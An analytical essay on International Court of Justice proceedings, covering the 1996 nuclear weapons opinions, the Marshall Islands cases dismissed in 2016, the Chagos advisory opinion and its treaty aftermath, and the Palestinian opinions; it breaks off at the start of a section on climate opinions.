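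## Nuclear weapons before the Court: the 1996 opinions and the Marshall Islands cases

European human rights law gives a government little scope to complain about a danger that crosses its border, and a nuclear war would cross most borders. Opponents of nuclear weapons went to the International Court of Justice instead. Between 1993 and 2016 they tried both advisory opinions and state lawsuits, neither of which requires an individual victim. Two UN bodies asked for advisory opinions, and in July 1996 the Court answered one request and declined the other. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states, but it lost in October 2016 without a ruling on whether any of them had broken the law. No other cases at the Court have dealt so directly with a technology that could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

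### Two requests for an opinion

The requests grew out of a campaign called the World Court Project. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) lists its leaders as the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms, the International Peace Bureau and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. None of these groups could put a question to the Court, so they had to persuade governments to do it through a UN body.

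In May 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, voted 73 to 40 to ask the Court whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, including the WHO's constitution. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked a broader question, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered the General Assembly's request even though fewer than half of the UN's members had voted for it (78 to 43, with 38 abstentions).

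The judges heard both requests together in the autumn of 1995. Thirty-five states had filed written statements on the WHO's question. For the General Assembly's question, Nonpro Archive's *Legality of the threat of use of nuclear weapons* (2023) counts written statements from 28 states and oral statements from 22. Some governments gave speaking time to people with first-hand experience of the weapons. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke in Japan's delegation, and Lijon Eknilang spoke in that of the Marshall Islands. She was a local councillor from Rongelap, an atoll contaminated by fallout from an American test in 1954.

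### Why the health agency could not ask

In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), its answer to the WHO, the Court applied three conditions to a request from a specialised agency:

- The General Assembly must have authorised the agency to request opinions.
- The question must be a legal one.
- The question must arise within the scope of the agency's activities.

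The WHO met the first two conditions. The judges added that a question with political aspects can still be a legal question, and that the motives behind a request and the political effects of an answer are irrelevant to jurisdiction. But they held by eleven votes to three that the request failed the third condition, so they had no power to answer it.

The judges determined what the WHO's activities were by reading its constitution as a treaty and looking at its practice. In the Court's view, the 22 functions listed in the constitution allowed the organisation to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity, and to take preventive measures. But the question concerned the legality of using the weapons, and the WHO's work did not depend on that, because doctors would face the same injuries whether or not an attack was lawful.

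The WHO's assembly had anticipated this point, reasoning that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only treatment, and prevention required clarity about the law. The judges replied that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its listed functions. They also quoted the WHO's own expert group, which had written in 1987 that it was not for the group to outline the political steps that would remove the threat.

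The Court also gave two more general arguments for the refusal. First, states have general competence in international law, but an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it and those it needs to use them, which the Court called the "principle of speciality". Second, under the UN Charter's system, the UN has general powers and each agency covers one sector, and the use of force and the regulation of weapons belong to the UN. The judges wrote that the word "specialised" would mean very little if an agency needed to show only that a weapon could affect its objectives.

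The resolution passed with the required majority, but this did not cure the defect, because a majority cannot give an organisation powers it lacks. The General Assembly had "welcomed" the request, but that was political support, not a ruling on the WHO's competence. Mentioning the WHO's constitution in the question did not help either, because the organisation could not ask for an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions.

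The argument about the UN system is the strongest part of the opinion, since a nuclear war would harm almost every agency's work. The claim that legality is immaterial to health work is weaker. The WHO's functions include proposing treaties on health, and anyone who drafts a treaty about a hazard needs to know what the law already forbids. Still, the refusal leaves agencies some room to request opinions. In 1980 the Court answered the WHO's question about its agreement with Egypt, which concerned the organisation's own legal position. A request about governments' duties to report radiation injuries to the WHO might also have succeeded. An agency that wanted to ask about AI would have to frame its question just as carefully.

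### What the judges told the General Assembly

The General Assembly had no such difficulty, because the Charter lets it ask about any legal question and gives it a role in disarmament. Some governments urged the Court to use its discretion to refuse, arguing that the question was vague and abstract, that the Assembly had not explained why it wanted an answer, and that an opinion might disrupt disarmament talks. The judges found no compelling reason to refuse and agreed to answer by thirteen votes to one, with Shigeru Oda of Japan voting against.

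The conclusions of the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) came in six parts, on which the fourteen judges voted separately:

| Finding | Votes |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| No rule comprehensively and universally prohibits it as such | 11–3 |
| It is unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's rules on force | 14–0 |
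| It must also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| It would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence | 7–7, carried by the President's casting vote |
| There is an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to conclude the negotiations | 14–0 |

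The judges saw a customary ban on nuclear weapons beginning to emerge but could not say that it existed. Custom requires states to follow a practice because they believe the law demands it. Opponents had hoped that half a century without nuclear war and many General Assembly resolutions condemning the weapons had produced such a ban. But the nuclear powers and their allies had relied throughout on deterrence, the threat to use the weapons if attacked, and had voted against many of the resolutions or abstained. A group of powerful states can prevent a customary ban by openly preparing to do what it would forbid.

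The judges got further with the general law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. It covers even weapons that nobody had imagined when states agreed to the rules. The judges thought that using nuclear weapons was "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements. But they did not feel able to rule out every use, and they pointed to each state's right to survival and the long practice of deterrence. They therefore reached no conclusion about a case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake".

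The even split on this paragraph overstates support for the weapons. Three of the seven judges who voted against it, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma, did so because they considered any use of nuclear weapons unlawful. Counting the seven in favour, ten of the fourteen judges thought it at least generally unlawful. Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, objected that a court asked about the law should not reply that it cannot tell. President Mohammed Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried the paragraph, wrote that nobody should read it as leaving open the possibility of lawful use.

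Campaigners have sometimes overstated what the Court decided. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet for disarmament advocates, describes the opinion as ruling that nuclear weapons are generally illegal. The General Assembly had asked about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the Court did not hold that possession alone was unlawful.

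The unanimous paragraph on disarmament addressed a question the Court had not been asked. It rests on Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968). Under that treaty, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states, the other parties renounce the weapons, and every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The judges read this as an obligation not only to hold talks but also to achieve "a precise result", complete nuclear disarmament. It is unclear whether states outside the treaty share the obligation, because the Court refers to the parties in its reasoning but states in its conclusion only that an obligation exists.

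One passage in the 1996 opinion had more influence on environmental law than on nuclear weapons. The judges recognised that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control. They did not prohibit nuclear weapons on this basis, because they doubted that states had meant environmental treaties to take away their right of self-defence, but they said that a state must weigh environmental damage when it judges whether force is necessary and proportionate. The Court relied on the same duty of prevention in its 2025 climate opinion.

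### From the opinion to a lawsuit

In December 1996 the General Assembly called on all states to begin negotiations the following year on a convention to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons. It has passed a similar resolution every year since, but the nuclear-armed states never began such negotiations. In 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons after talks in which no nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty's preamble repeats the Court's statement on disarmament almost word for word.

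The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of a few tens of thousands of people, sought a binding judgment to the same effect. The United States had tested nuclear weapons there from 1946 to 1958, while it administered the islands for the UN. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed nine applications, against the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and against India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

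The 1968 treaty has no clause giving the Court jurisdiction over disputes, so the Marshall Islands could compel a state to appear only if that state had made an optional clause declaration. India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had made one. In a covering letter reproduced in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2014), the Marshall Islands' foreign minister asked the other six states to consent to jurisdiction for the purposes of the case. None did, and the Court never entered those applications in its list.

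The three remaining cases were against Britain, India and Pakistan. Britain's declaration excluded claims by any state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier, so the Marshall Islands waited exactly a year after depositing its own declaration with the UN before suing. It accused Britain of breaching Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an equivalent rule of customary law, by renewing its nuclear weapons and opposing other governments' attempts to start negotiations. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the claims against them relied on customary law alone. In each case the Marshall Islands asked the Court to declare the respondent in breach and order it to comply within one year, if necessary by starting negotiations itself.

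Britain raised five preliminary objections, none of them to standing. It said that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands applied, that reservations to the two countries' declarations excluded the claim on two separate grounds, that the Court could not decide the case in the absence of the other nuclear powers, and that a judgment would have no practical effect.

### Why the Court found no dispute

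The International Court of Justice can decide only disputes, so Belgium could not add a claim under customary law to its case against Senegal that it had not raised beforehand. In its 2016 judgment in the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, the Court restated this requirement in stricter terms. The parties must hold clearly opposite views about whether one of them is performing an obligation, and the evidence must show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the claimant positively opposed its views.

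The Marshall Islands had never raised the matter with Britain directly, although senior British officials had visited the country. It relied on two speeches. At the UN in September 2013, its foreign minister had urged all nuclear-weapon states to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament. The judges said this was encouragement, not an accusation. In February 2014 its delegate told a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. That was an accusation, but Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the delegate had not said what Britain in particular was doing wrong. The judges concluded that the speech did not call for a British reply, so they could not infer a dispute from Britain's silence.

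The Court also rejected the Marshall Islands' other arguments. The Marshall Islands pointed to a General Assembly resolution of December 2013 that called for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, which it had supported and Britain had opposed. The Court answered that such resolutions contain many propositions, and that a vote does not show a government's view on each of them. The Marshall Islands also said that its application, and Britain's rejection of it, showed beyond doubt that a dispute existed. The Court held that a claimant cannot create a dispute by suing, since the respondent would have had no chance to react to the complaint beforehand.

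On this objection the Court divided eight to eight in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham used his casting vote for Britain. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian case, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the objection to jurisdiction raised by India* (2016), and the same in Pakistan's. Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf voted to uphold the objections of India and Pakistan but not Britain's. He thought that a dispute with Britain had begun to form, partly because Britain and the Marshall Islands were both parties to the 1968 treaty.

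The judges from China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted with the majority. Their votes attracted attention but are poor evidence of their motives. Abraham, the French judge, explained that he had disagreed with the Court's stricter approach when it began in a 2011 case between Georgia and Russia, but now felt bound by it.

### The dissents

James Crawford, an Australian judge who had been counsel for Solomon Islands at the 1995 hearings, wrote the most thorough criticism. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford*, he wrote that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever before rejected an entire case because there was no dispute when the claimant applied. He found that none of the decisions the majority cited had made the respondent's awareness of the complaint a legal requirement. In some, the Court had simply noted that the respondent knew of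 it. In Belgium's case, the Court could infer from the governments' long correspondence that they had no dispute over customary law.

Crawford also argued that some disagreements are multilateral from the start. In *South West Africa* in 1962, the Court had said that states which had argued with South Africa collectively at the UN did not need to go through the "formality and pretence" of negotiating with it one by one. By 2014 a large group of governments had been accusing the nuclear powers of breaching Article VI for years, and the Marshall Islands had joined them. Britain was openly a nuclear power, so it hardly mattered that the speech at Nayarit had not named it.

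Other dissenters attacked the test itself. Julia Sebutinde objected that it requires the Court to look into the mind of a state. Patrick Robinson argued that a respondent's chance to reply is a matter of fair procedure and does not help to define a dispute. Mohamed Bennouna and Antônio Cançado Trindade both accused the majority of formalism. Bedjaoui, who had retired from the Court and sat in the case as the Marshall Islands' appointee, wrote that the country needed only to send Britain a diplomatic note of a few lines to apply again.

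The majority reasonably worried that governments that accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance will lose confidence in the system if others can sue without warning. Judge Xue Hanqin expressed this concern best in the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016). But the Court was already able to overlook a defect that the claimant could easily repair. In 2008 it let Croatia's genocide case against Serbia continue although one condition had not been met when Croatia applied, because it saw no point in making a claimant start again. After two years of pleadings, Britain knew precisely what the Marshall Islands thought of its conduct. Even in the majority, Judges Giorgio Gaja and Dalveer Bhandari were uneasy that the Court had not ruled on other objections, which were bound to return if the claimant refiled.

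### Standing, and the powers that were not in court

The judgments do not settle whether any state may sue over the duty to disarm, because the Court never reached that question. The majority said only that the Marshall Islands had "special reasons for concern" because of the nuclear tests, and that the Court still needed jurisdiction. Two judges went further than the majority and took opposing views.

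Xue thought that the case served the interests of the international community more than those of the Marshall Islands. She repeated her point from Belgium's case that *Barcelona Traction* had left the question of standing open, but did not mention that the Court had since upheld Belgium's standing over her dissent. Crawford wrote that it was now established that states can be parties to disputes about obligations even when they have "no specific material interests" in the performance of those obligations. He cited Article 48 of the International Law Commission's text, which he had steered to completion. The Court's 2022 ruling for The Gambia supported his view, at least for treaties.

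Peter Tomka raised a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. He agreed with the dissenters that a dispute existed but voted against hearing the case, making the Court's decision not to proceed nine to seven. He reasoned that disarmament requires all the nuclear powers to balance their security interests against one another, so the Court could not fairly judge whether Britain was negotiating in good faith without hearing why the others had acted as they did. He stressed that the *Monetary Gold* rule, which had defeated Portugal's case over East Timor, did not apply because the judges would not have to find any absent state in breach. His objection is broader and could apply to any duty that states can perform only together.

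Crawford answered that a state can breach a duty to negotiate by its own conduct, for instance by refusing to take part in talks. The Court could say so without judging any other state, even if it could not order absent states to negotiate. How much their absence mattered would depend on what Article VI requires, which the Court could decide only at the merits stage. I find Crawford more convincing on whether the Court could hear the case and Tomka more convincing on what a judgment would have achieved.

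### The awareness test since 2016

Claimants adapted quickly. On 11 October 2019, The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note stating that Myanmar was in breach of the Genocide Convention. Myanmar did not reply, and The Gambia sued a month later. In its objections, Myanmar argued that a dispute required both sides to be aware that they held opposite views, and that its silence did not show such awareness.

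The Court rejected this in its 2022 ruling. It repeated the test from the Marshall Islands cases but held that a respondent does not have to oppose the claim expressly, since otherwise it could block any case by saying nothing. The judges considered the note alongside speeches that both governments had made at the UN General Assembly that September and the reports of the UN fact-finding mission, which Myanmar had publicly rejected. Because the allegations were grave and Myanmar had long known of them, the judges inferred from its month of silence that it disagreed.

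South Africa allowed even less time. It sent a note to Israel's embassy on 21 December 2023 and sued eight days later. Israel complained that it had not had a reasonable opportunity to respond, but the Court provisionally found that a dispute existed. It relied in part on a speech at the UN on 12 December, with Israel represented, in which South Africa had said that Israel was acting contrary to the Genocide Convention.

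These rulings relax the test but keep it in place. The Court accepted in 2016 that a speech at an international meeting can count as evidence of a dispute, and it still can if it identifies the state and the conduct. The Marshall Islands had criticised nine governments at once for a policy they had followed for decades, whereas The Gambia and South Africa each accused one government of particular acts.

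### How Britain narrowed its consent

Bedjaoui had warned that the judgment might encourage Britain to withdraw its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Britain did not withdraw, but on 22 February 2017, less than five months after the judgment, it issued a new declaration with more exceptions. The government said in a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, *International Court of Justice*, 2017) that it was adding to the declaration two elements of its arguments against the Marshall Islands.

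The first requires a claimant to notify Britain of the dispute in writing at least six months before applying to the Court, and to say that it intends to apply if the two sides cannot settle (United Nations, 2017). The Court had held in 2016 that claimants need not give such notice unless a declaration requires it, so Britain added this requirement to its own.

Under the second, Britain excludes any claim connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons unless all five nuclear-weapon states of the 1968 treaty take part in the case. The minister, Alan Duncan, told Parliament that Britain's actions could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation", Inside Story reported. The reservation matches Tomka's objection, and in practice it blocks all such claims, because China, France, Russia and the United States do not accept the Court's jurisdiction under the optional clause. BASIC, a British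 disarmament think tank, points out in *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* that the exclusion would apply even if Britain fired the weapons.

The declaration also excludes any claim that is substantially the same as one already submitted to the Court by the same state or another. On its face, that rules out a second claim by the Marshall Islands, and it would let one state's badly prepared claim prevent every other state from bringing a similar one.

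The six-month notice requirement also gives Britain time to add another exception or withdraw before a claimant can apply, because Britain accepts the Court's jurisdiction only until it gives notice to end that acceptance. Tomka had identified this danger in 2016, when he argued against requiring claimants to give advance notice. Once a state has applied, changes to the respondent's declaration do not affect that case.

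The other two respondents also issued new declarations, Pakistan in March 2017 and India in September 2019. Both declarations exclude matters of national security. The Court respects such exclusions even when a government adopts them with a particular dispute in mind. In 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its fisheries enforcement in part of the Atlantic beyond its own waters. The next year it seized a Spanish trawler there, and in 1998 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over Spain's complaint.

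### What better preparation could have changed

The defect that ended the Marshall Islands cases was the easiest to fix. Before applying, the government could have sent each respondent a note that named it, cited Article VI and customary law separately, listed the conduct it objected to, and asked for a reply by a fixed date. The note to Britain would have listed the renewal of its submarine-launched missiles and its votes against negotiations. Such a note takes little effort, and after the ruling for The Gambia, a respondent gains little by ignoring it. Britain's counsel conceded in 2016 that acute urgency or the severity of the conduct might sometimes make prior written notice unnecessary, which could matter to a state that discovers a danger late.

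A claimant could also have reduced the problem of the absent powers by asking for less. An order to negotiate a worldwide convention within a year depends on other states, while a declaration that Britain had breached Article VI by refusing to attend particular talks depends on them much less, if at all. This narrower request would not have satisfied Tomka, but he was the only judge who found that a dispute existed and still thought the absence of the other powers should end the case.

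However well the Marshall Islands had prepared, it could not have brought China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia or the United States before the Court, because none of them had consented and the 1968 treaty contains no clause that would have supplied their consent. A claimant also cannot do anything about a reservation that a government adopts before the application arrives. The Marshall Islands had from the judgment until February 2017 to send Britain the note that Bedjaoui had described, but it did not apply again. Judge Hisashi Owada had already cautioned that the Court would still have had to rule on Britain's remaining objections.

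## The Chagos opinion (2019): the consent objection and the effect of a non-binding ruling

Long before the Marshall Islands sued, Britain had excluded disputes with other members of the Commonwealth, an association made up mostly of former British colonies, from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Mauritius joined the Commonwealth at independence, so it could not sue Britain over the Chagos Archipelago, a group of islands in the Indian Ocean that Britain had kept when it gave up the rest of the colony. In 2019 Mauritius obtained much of what it would have asked for in a lawsuit through an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested from the Court.

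### How Britain kept the islands

Britain took Mauritius from France in 1810 and governed Chagos as its dependency, although the two are about 2,200 kilometres apart. In 1964 the United States expressed interest in a military facility on Diego Garcia, the largest of the islands. The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019) cites a Foreign Office memorandum from the planning stage. British officials thought they could detach the islands without Mauritian consent, but they expected criticism at the UN to lose most of its force if Mauritian ministers accepted the plan first.

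In September 1965 Mauritius's premier and other representatives agreed in principle to separating the Chagos Islands from the colony, on condition that Britain would eventually return them. Britain made the islands a separate colony that November, and Mauritius became independent without them in March 1968. Between 1967 and 1973 Britain removed the islanders or stopped them from coming back. It evicted up to 2,000 people, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026).

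Mauritius has demanded the islands since 1980. In 2004, when it talked of leaving the Commonwealth in order to sue, Britain extended its exception to former members. Mauritius then tried the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a state can take some disputes to arbitration without the other side's consent. Britain had declared a marine protected area around Chagos in 2010. Mauritius argued that only the coastal state could do that, and that Britain was not the coastal state.

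In March 2015 the arbitrators held that they could not decide the dispute over sovereignty, because it did not concern the interpretation or application of the Convention. But they found that Britain had breached the Convention when it created the protected area, and that its promise to return the islands once it no longer needed them for defence was legally binding. The promise, however, set no date, and at the end of 2016 Britain's agreement with the United States over the islands was extended for another twenty years.

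On 22 June 2017 the General Assembly asked the Court for an opinion, by 94 votes to 15 with 65 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Seeking International Court's Advisory Opinion*. Without mentioning sovereignty, it asked whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius in 1968 and what legal consequences followed from Britain's continued administration of Chagos.

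### The consent objection, from Eastern Carelia to Western Sahara

Several governments told the Court that Mauritius was using the General Assembly's request to get a ruling on a territorial dispute that Britain had never agreed to litigate. If judges allow this, a government's refusal to accept the Court's jurisdiction protects it only until its opponent has enough votes in the Assembly.

The consent objection succeeded in 1923, when the Permanent Court of International Justice declined to give the League of Nations an advisory opinion on Eastern Carelia, a part of Soviet Russia bordering Finland. Finland said that Russia had bound itself to give the region autonomy when the two countries made peace in 1920, and Russia denied it. Russia did not belong to the League and refused to take part. The judges reasoned that an answer would in substance have decided a dispute that Russia had not agreed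 to submit. They also doubted they could establish the facts without Russia.

The present Court has never refused a request on this ground. In 1950 it answered one about the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania over those governments' objections, reasoning that it gives its opinion to the UN organ that asked, not to states.

The closest precedent for Chagos was the Court's 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, a Spanish colony that Morocco claimed. In 1974 Morocco proposed taking the dispute to the Court jointly, but Spain did not agree. The Assembly then asked what legal ties the territory had had with Morocco and Mauritania when Spain colonised it. The Court accepted that it would have a compelling reason to refuse if an answer "would have the effect of circumventing" the principle of consent, but it found no circumvention here. It reasoned that Spain, unlike Soviet Russia in 1923,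 belonged to the organisation requesting the opinion, that the controversy had arisen during the Assembly's own work on the territory, and that an answer about the 1880s would not affect Spain's present powers there.

### Did the Court answer it in 2019?

The judges quoted the Western Sahara test and again found no circumvention. In their view the Assembly wanted guidance on decolonisation, a subject on which it had been active since the first years of the UN, rather than the settlement of a territorial dispute. The issues were inseparable from that "broader frame of reference", and ruling on points that Britain and Mauritius disputed would not mean that the judges were dealing with a bilateral dispute. They voted twelve to two to answer the request.

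Judges Peter Tomka and Joan Donoghue voted against giving the opinion. Donoghue thought it circumvented the United Kingdom's lack of consent, which the Western Sahara test forbids. Tomka was concerned that one party to a dispute could now bring it to the Court through the General Assembly, even if the Assembly had not been dealing with the matter.

The consent objection had good grounds. The Assembly was actively supervising Western Sahara when it asked for an opinion on it, whereas Mauritius had come off the UN's list of colonies in 1968 and, as opponents of the request pointed out, Chagos had never been on it. The Court replied only that the Assembly decides for itself whether it needs an opinion. The Court's answer on Western Sahara had been largely historical, but this time it told Britain to leave Chagos, which is roughly what Mauritius would have sought in a lawsuit.

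The majority's better argument is that the dispute was about decolonization. In December 1965, within six weeks of the detachment, the General Assembly had called on Britain not to dismember Mauritius. If granting independence to the rest of a colony made the detached part a matter for two governments alone, the Assembly would lose its oversight just when the colonial power had done what the Assembly warned against. This explains why the Court could answer about Chagos, but it doesn't justify so loose a test, because a determined majority can find a broader frame of reference for almost any dispute the UN has discussed.

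The consent objection has much less force against a question about all states, because a general question need not decide anyone's dispute. In 1996 the Court answered the Assembly's question about nuclear weapons, although only a handful of governments had them and most of those governments opposed the request. But a body that asks a general question gives up a finding against a named government. The Assembly got such a finding about Chagos because its question was so close to a lawsuit, while the climate request, which was worded generally, did not produce one.

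### From the opinion to a treaty

On the substance, the judges held that Britain could not rely on the 1965 agreement. Mauritius was a colony under British authority, so its ministers' consent did not make an international agreement, and that consent did not freely express the people's will. Britain had therefore detached the islands unlawfully. Its administration of them was a continuing wrongful act that it had to end "as rapidly as possible". Because self-determination is an obligation *erga omnes* (owed to all states), every UN member had to co-operate in completing the decolonisation of Mauritius. Each conclusion passed by thirteen votes to one. Donoghue, who thought the Court should not have answered, voted against.

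Three months later the Assembly voted 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain withdraw within six months. The United Nations' *General Assembly Welcomes International Court of Justice Opinion on Chagos Archipelago* lists the six as Australia, Hungary, Israel, the Maldives, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support had grown by 22 votes since the request. Britain let the deadline pass. In the UK government's *United Nations Secretary General's Report*, a statement on a UN report of June 2020, it still maintained that the Court and the Assembly were not the appropriate places to deal with the matter.

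The opinion soon came up in a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives, whose waters meet those of Chagos. Mauritius had brought the case before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Maldives argued that there was no boundary to draw unless Mauritius owned Chagos. Relying on the *Monetary Gold* rule, it added that the chamber could not decide who owned Chagos without Britain as a party.

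The ITLOS chamber rejected the argument in *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary Between Mauritius and Maldives* (2021). It reasoned that although an advisory opinion does not bind states, its legal conclusions have no less authority than those in a judgment because the ICJ reaches them with the same rigour. The chamber inferred from those conclusions that Mauritius had sovereignty, which the ICJ had never explicitly stated. It therefore treated Britain's claim as a mere assertion and held that the case could proceed without Britain. The chamber drew the boundary in 2023 but, according to Fietta's *ITLOS delimits maritime boundary in Mauritius v. Maldives*, rejected Mauritius's claim to seabed beyond 200 nautical miles.

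Mauritius used an advisory opinion to get around that rule, which Portugal had failed to do with UN resolutions in the East Timor case. A government whose case depends on the conduct of an absent state might therefore first ask the Assembly to request an opinion on that conduct. This might not work, because the chamber's ruling does not bind the Court. Eichberger (2021), in *The Legal Effect of ICJ Advisory Opinions Redefined?*, calls the chamber's reading of an opinion's legal effect progressive, meaning that it goes beyond settled law.

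Britain opened negotiations in 2022, and the two governments signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. It would give Mauritius sovereignty over all the islands and let Britain keep using Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, for at least £120 million a year. Anadolu's *British premier seeks to 'recast' UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government defended the deal partly by arguing that international courts might rule Britain's claim unlawful. The non-binding opinion thus seems to have influenced Britain through the fear of a binding ruling, most plausibly from another law of the sea tribunal that could start from the 2021 decision. But governments also like to present concessions as legal necessities, so it is hard to measure how much the opinion mattered to the British government.

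The treaty has not taken effect. The United States welcomed it in 2025, but in January 2026 President Donald Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". Opponents in the House of Lords argued that ratification would breach the 1966 agreement between Britain and the United States on the islands. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) rejects that argument. The bill to implement the treaty ran out of time in May 2026. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain could not go ahead without American support, and in November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of reworking the arrangement.

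Mauritius's prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, has demanded a clear road map by the end of December 2026. Otherwise, Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reports, his government reserves the right to use other means under international law. Ramgoolam also argues that Britain may not defeat the purpose of the treaty it signed while ratification is pending. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) contends that by offering the long lease Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the shifting priorities of great powers. That may be right, but Britain probably would not have signed anything without the lease. Like the Rohingya, the Chagossians depend on governments. The Court left their resettlement to the Assembly, and in November an English appeal court dismissed a challenge by islanders who wanted Britain to reconsider their right to return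 before any transfer.

### What other states must do: the Palestinian opinions

All UN members, including the United States, have a duty to co-operate over Chagos, but the Court did not say what that duty requires. Some participants had asked it to add that other states must not recognise Britain's administration or help to maintain it. The Court did not do so, although it had found that states had those duties in an earlier opinion.

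In July 2004 the Court advised the Assembly on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. The Court rejected Israel's consent objection because it regarded the matter as a concern of the UN and not only of Israel and the Palestinians. The judges found, by fourteen votes to one, that the barrier's route through occupied territory was unlawful. They also held that Israel had breached obligations owed to all states (*erga omnes*), including the obligation to respect Palestinian self-determination. Other states therefore had a duty not to recognise the resulting situation or help maintain it. Judge Pieter Kooijmans agreed that the barrier was unlawful but voted against the part on other states' duties, because he could not see what a duty not to recognise a wall would involve in practice.

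The Court was more specific on 19 July 2024, when it found Israel's continued presence in the Occupied Palestinian Territory itself unlawful and said it must end as rapidly as possible. It said other governments must distinguish between Israel and the territory in their dealings, avoid trade that could entrench the occupation, and take steps to prevent trade and investment that help to maintain it. A ministry can turn these duties into customs rules. The General Assembly later asked for a further opinion, "on a priority basis and with the utmost urgency", on Israel's duties towards the UN and other organisations working in the territory, according to the International Court of Justice. The Court gave it in October 2025, ten months after the request, and held that Israel had to agree to and facilitate relief supplies, including those from UN bodies. The request covered only Israel's obligations,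 and the Court set out no comparable list for other states.

Israel rejected all three opinions. The barrier still stands, and Israel did not withdraw by September 2025, the Assembly's deadline for ending the occupation. A few other governments have acted on the 2024 opinion. Slovenia banned imports from Israeli settlements in August 2025, and Spain adopted a similar ban the following month. Most of Israel's trading partners have done far less, and a government that ignores its duties as a third state is unlikely to face a judgment, since any claimant would again need its consent to jurisdiction.

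### Why some governments respond

Morocco's reaction to the Western Sahara opinion was harsher than any of these. The Court found no tie of territorial sovereignty between Morocco and Western Sahara. The same day, King Hassan II announced a mass march into the territory, and Morocco controls most of it today. An opinion alone achieves little against a government that wants the territory more than it fears the legal consequences.

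Britain differed from Morocco and Israel in ways that probably mattered more than the quality of the Court's reasoning. It wanted the islands for the base, which it could keep even if it gave up sovereignty. It was also exposed to further litigation under a treaty it did not want to leave, and it was losing UN votes to countries whose support it needed elsewhere. Even so, Britain took three years to start negotiating and six to sign, and one ally's change of mind then stopped ratification.

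The Assembly can keep up some pressure by returning to a subject. In May 2026 it called on states to comply with the climate opinion and asked for a report on how to advance compliance (United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024)). States can also agree beforehand to treat an opinion as decisive, as the parties to the 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the UN do for disputes between the UN and a member state. The Court gave such an opinion in 1999, after Malaysia's courts had allowed lawsuits against a UN human rights expert over remarks in a magazine interview.

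## The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

The Chagos request divided the General Assembly because it was clearly aimed at Britain. The Assembly's March 2023 request for an opinion on climate change named no state, and no government called for a vote. By the time the Court answered in July 2025, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had given their own advisory opinions on climate change, each at the request of only a few states. A lawyers' association had also put a similar question to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. None of these requests required proof of injury. The opinions issued so far are the fullest judicial account of what a state must do about a danger it shares with the whole world.

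### From a law school to the General Assembly

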